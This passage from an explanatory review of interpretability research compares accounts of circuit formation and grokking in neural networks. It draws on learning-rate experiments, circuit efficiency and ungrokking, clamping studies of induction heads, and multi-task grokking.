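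Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. Shah pointed out that a network that had memorized its data perfectly would have no gradients left to change it, so the memorization must be imperfect. The network might, for example, give the right answer a probability of 0.95. In Shah's account, the weights then move more or less at random until they reach the general circuit, which is simpler and can quickly get to 0.99. Shah thought shallow circuits probably do combine into more general ones in most networks, but doubted that this explains grokking, because grokking is unusual.

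Pope and Shah also disagree about the occasional spikes in training loss during grokking. Pope took them for moments when several circuits merge into one, while Shah took them for failed attempts to find the general circuit. Pope noted that in one run, the loss on new examples began to fall around step 13,000, about 10,000 steps before the training loss did. Shah agreed that this was important and that Shah's account didn't predict it.

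Shah proposed testing whether small gradients are all that slows the network down once it has found the general circuit. If so, a much higher learning rate should speed up the rest of grokking. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition. Raising the rate a hundredfold ruined accuracy, but raising it tenfold shortened grokking from about 1,700 steps to 150, which Shah considered fairly strong support for the explanation.

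Further runs were less favorable. In Pope's own experiments, training accuracy collapsed right after the learning rate increased, and the network never generalized at ten times the original rate, though it did at fifty. For a harder task involving permutations of five objects, Lieberum found no increase that helped. For modular division, five times the normal rate worked well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress when introduced during grokking. Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the learning rate and said this weakened the account. But the results don't support Pope's explanation either, since both explanations are compatible with faster learning at a higher rate.

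Pope suggested measuring how many outputs each neuron contributes to. If general circuits replace shallow ones, a small group of neurons should become important for many different outputs. Pope acknowledged that this result would show that the replacement happens, but not that more frequent reinforcement causes it.

### Which superposition?

*Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, a 2026 workshop abstract by Mircea and colleagues, applies similar ideas to language models. They propose that shared gradients lead to shared solutions, which by their nature generalize. They studied how circuits emerge, as one case of learning such solutions, and report that their hypothesis can explain it.

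The abstract contains no measurements and doesn't define "superposition". The word most likely refers to adding gradients together, not to features with overlapping directions. In the title, "shared gradient" seems to modify both nouns, meaning that training first discovers shared gradients and then superposes them. This reading also fits the group's earlier work on zero-sum learning, which attributes the faster progress of larger models to shared gradient directions and doesn't measure features.

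On this reading, the hypothesis is close to Chatterjee's and does not involve superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. Any new claim would have to be about how a network reaches weights at which the gradients of many examples agree.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) uses "gradient superposition" in yet another sense, to mean the sharing of responses across a model's whole computation, and contrasts this with dictionaries of features in activation space. Results about one kind of superposition therefore aren't evidence about another without an argument that connects them.

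### Circuit efficiency

Another explanation of grokking relies on weight decay instead of agreement between examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with small weights. Larger scores lower the loss by making the network more confident, while weight decay shrinks the weights. When several circuits fit the training data, these two pressures together favor the efficient ones.

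The example with G and mᵢ shows the difference from Pope's account. After memorizing 100 examples, the network has 100 weights of size 1, and their squares add up to 100. With G = 0.99 and every mᵢ = 0.01, it fits the data equally well, but the squares add up to only 0.99. Weak weight decay therefore moves the network from the first solution to nearly the second, even though the errors are already zero. Frequent reinforcement also leads to the second solution when everything starts at 0, but it can't move the network there after memorization.

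According to Varma and colleagues, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. They simulated two ready-made circuits, each with a strength equal to the product of two weights. One weight in each pair started at 0. The other started much lower for the general circuit than for the memorizing one, which delayed the general circuit's growth and produced grokking. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

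Their account also depends on the size of the dataset. Memorizing each additional example requires more total squared weight, while the general circuit handles new examples with the same weights. If the general circuit needed squared weights that add up to 1,000, and each memorized example added 1, memorizing would need less than the general circuit for datasets under 1,000 examples, so 1,000 would be the critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would return to memorizing if they continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. They confirmed this and named it ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found networks that improved late but only partially, in one case to 83% accuracy.

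Ungrokking is strong evidence for explaining circuit formation by efficiency rather than by frequency alone. The general circuit still gives the right answer on every example in the smaller dataset, so it should still receive the most reinforcement, and Pope's hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why it shrinks.

Circuit efficiency explains why a network switches from one circuit to another, but not how the general circuit forms in the first place. When Nanda and colleagues gave their transformer new random sequences at every step, it had no fixed set of examples to memorize, and its training and test losses were the same throughout. The induction circuit still formed abruptly, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't require a competing memorizing circuit. Grokking appeared only when they restricted the data to 512 sequences.

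Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training, can also cause the switch. In modular addition, it could take the place of weight decay, but the network never generalized without some form of regularization.

### Supplying the missing parts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence on how the parts of a circuit affect each other's growth. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of the characters for the model to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the answer in the sequence itself. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads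 formed.

To find out what caused the plateau, they used a method called clamping. In a model with a single induction head, they fixed some activations throughout training at the values a finished part would produce, and let the model learn the rest.

| Parts supplied from the start | Behavior of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
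| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact. One passes on the previous token, one matches it with the current token, and one copies the label. When the model has to learn only one, the loss falls smoothly, but when it has to learn several at once, each has little effect until the others have grown.

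A product of strengths behaves the same way. Suppose each missing part starts at 0.01, all other parts are at 1, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The output reaches 0.9 after about 2 units of time with one missing part, 6 with two and 100 with three. With three, it stays below 0.1 for the first 98 units.

The account also predicts that adding more kinds of characters should make matching harder and adding more labels should make copying harder. When Singh and colleagues trained the sub-circuits separately, each change slowed only the sub-circuit it was predicted to affect. Both changes delayed the complete circuit.

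The experiments also fit the conjecture about lucky starting weights. All eight heads in the second layer of the full model became induction heads to some degree. The strongest could do the task alone with 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one of the eight heads active. Each head learned the task this way, but later than the full model did. The fastest was the head that had become strongest in the full model.

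For the remaining heads, speed alone didn't predict the order. The head that formed second in the full model was the sixth fastest on its own. It may have benefited from previous-token heads that the first induction head had helped to train, since several induction heads read from the same previous-token heads. If so, gradient sharing helped because the heads reused one computation, which doesn't require a shortage of dimensions.

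The clamping experiments show that finished parts of a circuit speed up the growth of unfinished ones. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the gradients of different examples agreed or how much the features overlapped, so their results neither support nor contradict those parts of the explanation.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the account beyond induction heads with a theory for a general class of networks. Training slows near saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. The network learns increasingly complex solutions as it moves from one saddle to the next.

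*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a language model gains a capability depends heavily on its random starting weights. The capability appears at the same time as the model learns a relevant attention pattern. Inserting learned patterns into an earlier checkpoint could produce the capability there, much like clamping a missing part of a circuit.

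### Several tasks in one network

If gradient sharing helps circuits form, a network might learn each of several related tasks faster when trained on them together. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained small transformers on up to three tasks modulo 97: x + y, xy and x² + y². The tasks shared the same layers but had separate output weights.

Combining tasks delayed generalization. With the strongest weight decay, networks trained on one task generalized after about 2,000 to 3,700 steps, those trained on two after 9,700 to 16,100, and those trained on three after 13,100 to 26,400. The tasks may have competed for weights, but networks with more tasks also had more answers to memorize, which could explain the delay too.

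The two-task networks generalized on both tasks at almost the same time. At the strongest weight decay, the gradients of different tasks agreed moderately, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.38. At half that strength, the similarities ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, but the networks still generalized on both tasks around step 16,000, usually with only a few hundred steps between the two. Generalizing on both tasks together evidently did not require their gradients to agree. Without weight decay, no network generalized within 50,000 to 250,000 steps, as the efficiency account predicts.

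Related tasks did not reliably help each other, either. At the strongest weight decay, the three-task networks always learned xy first, then x² + y², then x + y. Xu suggests that x² + y² came second because it shares structure with multiplication. But at the weakest nonzero weight decay, x² + y² came last in two of three runs and first in the other.

Xu describes the result as "parameter-space superposition", in which the solutions to several tasks overlap in a small set of directions in weight space. The main evidence is that only about 4 to 8 of the principal directions in which the weights moved during training are enough to rebuild a working network. This doesn't show that the circuits share weights, because the number of directions needed depends on how much the path of the weights bends during training. If the weights moved in a straight line from their starting values to their final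 ones, a single direction would be enough to rebuild the network, whether or not its circuits were separate.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu argues for separation instead of superposition, partly because the output weights of different tasks are nearly perpendicular. This is also weak evidence, since random matrices of that size would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. Another reason for caution is that a follow-up, *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026), finds that the main directions of recent weight updates systematically miss the directions along which features form. In a network with four tasks, they were no better than random directions.

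### Where the predictions differ

These accounts are largely compatible because they explain different stages of circuit formation. Some starting weights happen to contain fragments of a circuit, agreement between examples determines which fragments grow, interaction between the parts causes the delay, and weight decay removes memorized answers. Each account also makes a prediction that the others do not.

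| Account | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Partial circuits at the start | Changing only the starting weights changes which heads form the circuit |
| Shared gradients | Weakening the agreement between examples delays the circuit, even if its parts start out equally strong |
| Interacting sub-circuits | Supplying all but one part removes the plateau |
| Circuit efficiency | A network that generalizes returns to memorizing if the dataset becomes small enough |
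| Overlapping features | Changing the overlap changes when the circuit forms, even if the width and the task stay the same |

The results on clamping and ungrokking confirm the predictions about sub-circuits and efficiency. For shared gradients, Chatterjee's experiment with wrong labels is suggestive, but it concerns whole networks rather than individual circuits, and wrong labels also make the task harder. Rofin and colleagues' measurement of the shared component shows that training at one position can build a feature at another, but it doesn't show that agreement between examples starts a circuit.

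Nobody has tested the prediction about overlapping features on a circuit with several parts. The closest result comes from the toy model of Chen and colleagues, where overlap speeds up early learning, but each feature in that model needs only a single connection.

Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show whether a lack of room delays circuits, because larger models have more heads as well as more width. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that larger models acquire capabilities earlier and more often, as we would expect if wider models had more room for circuits to form. The extra heads could also explain this, since in Singh's experiments additional heads sped up learning even though one was enough for the task.
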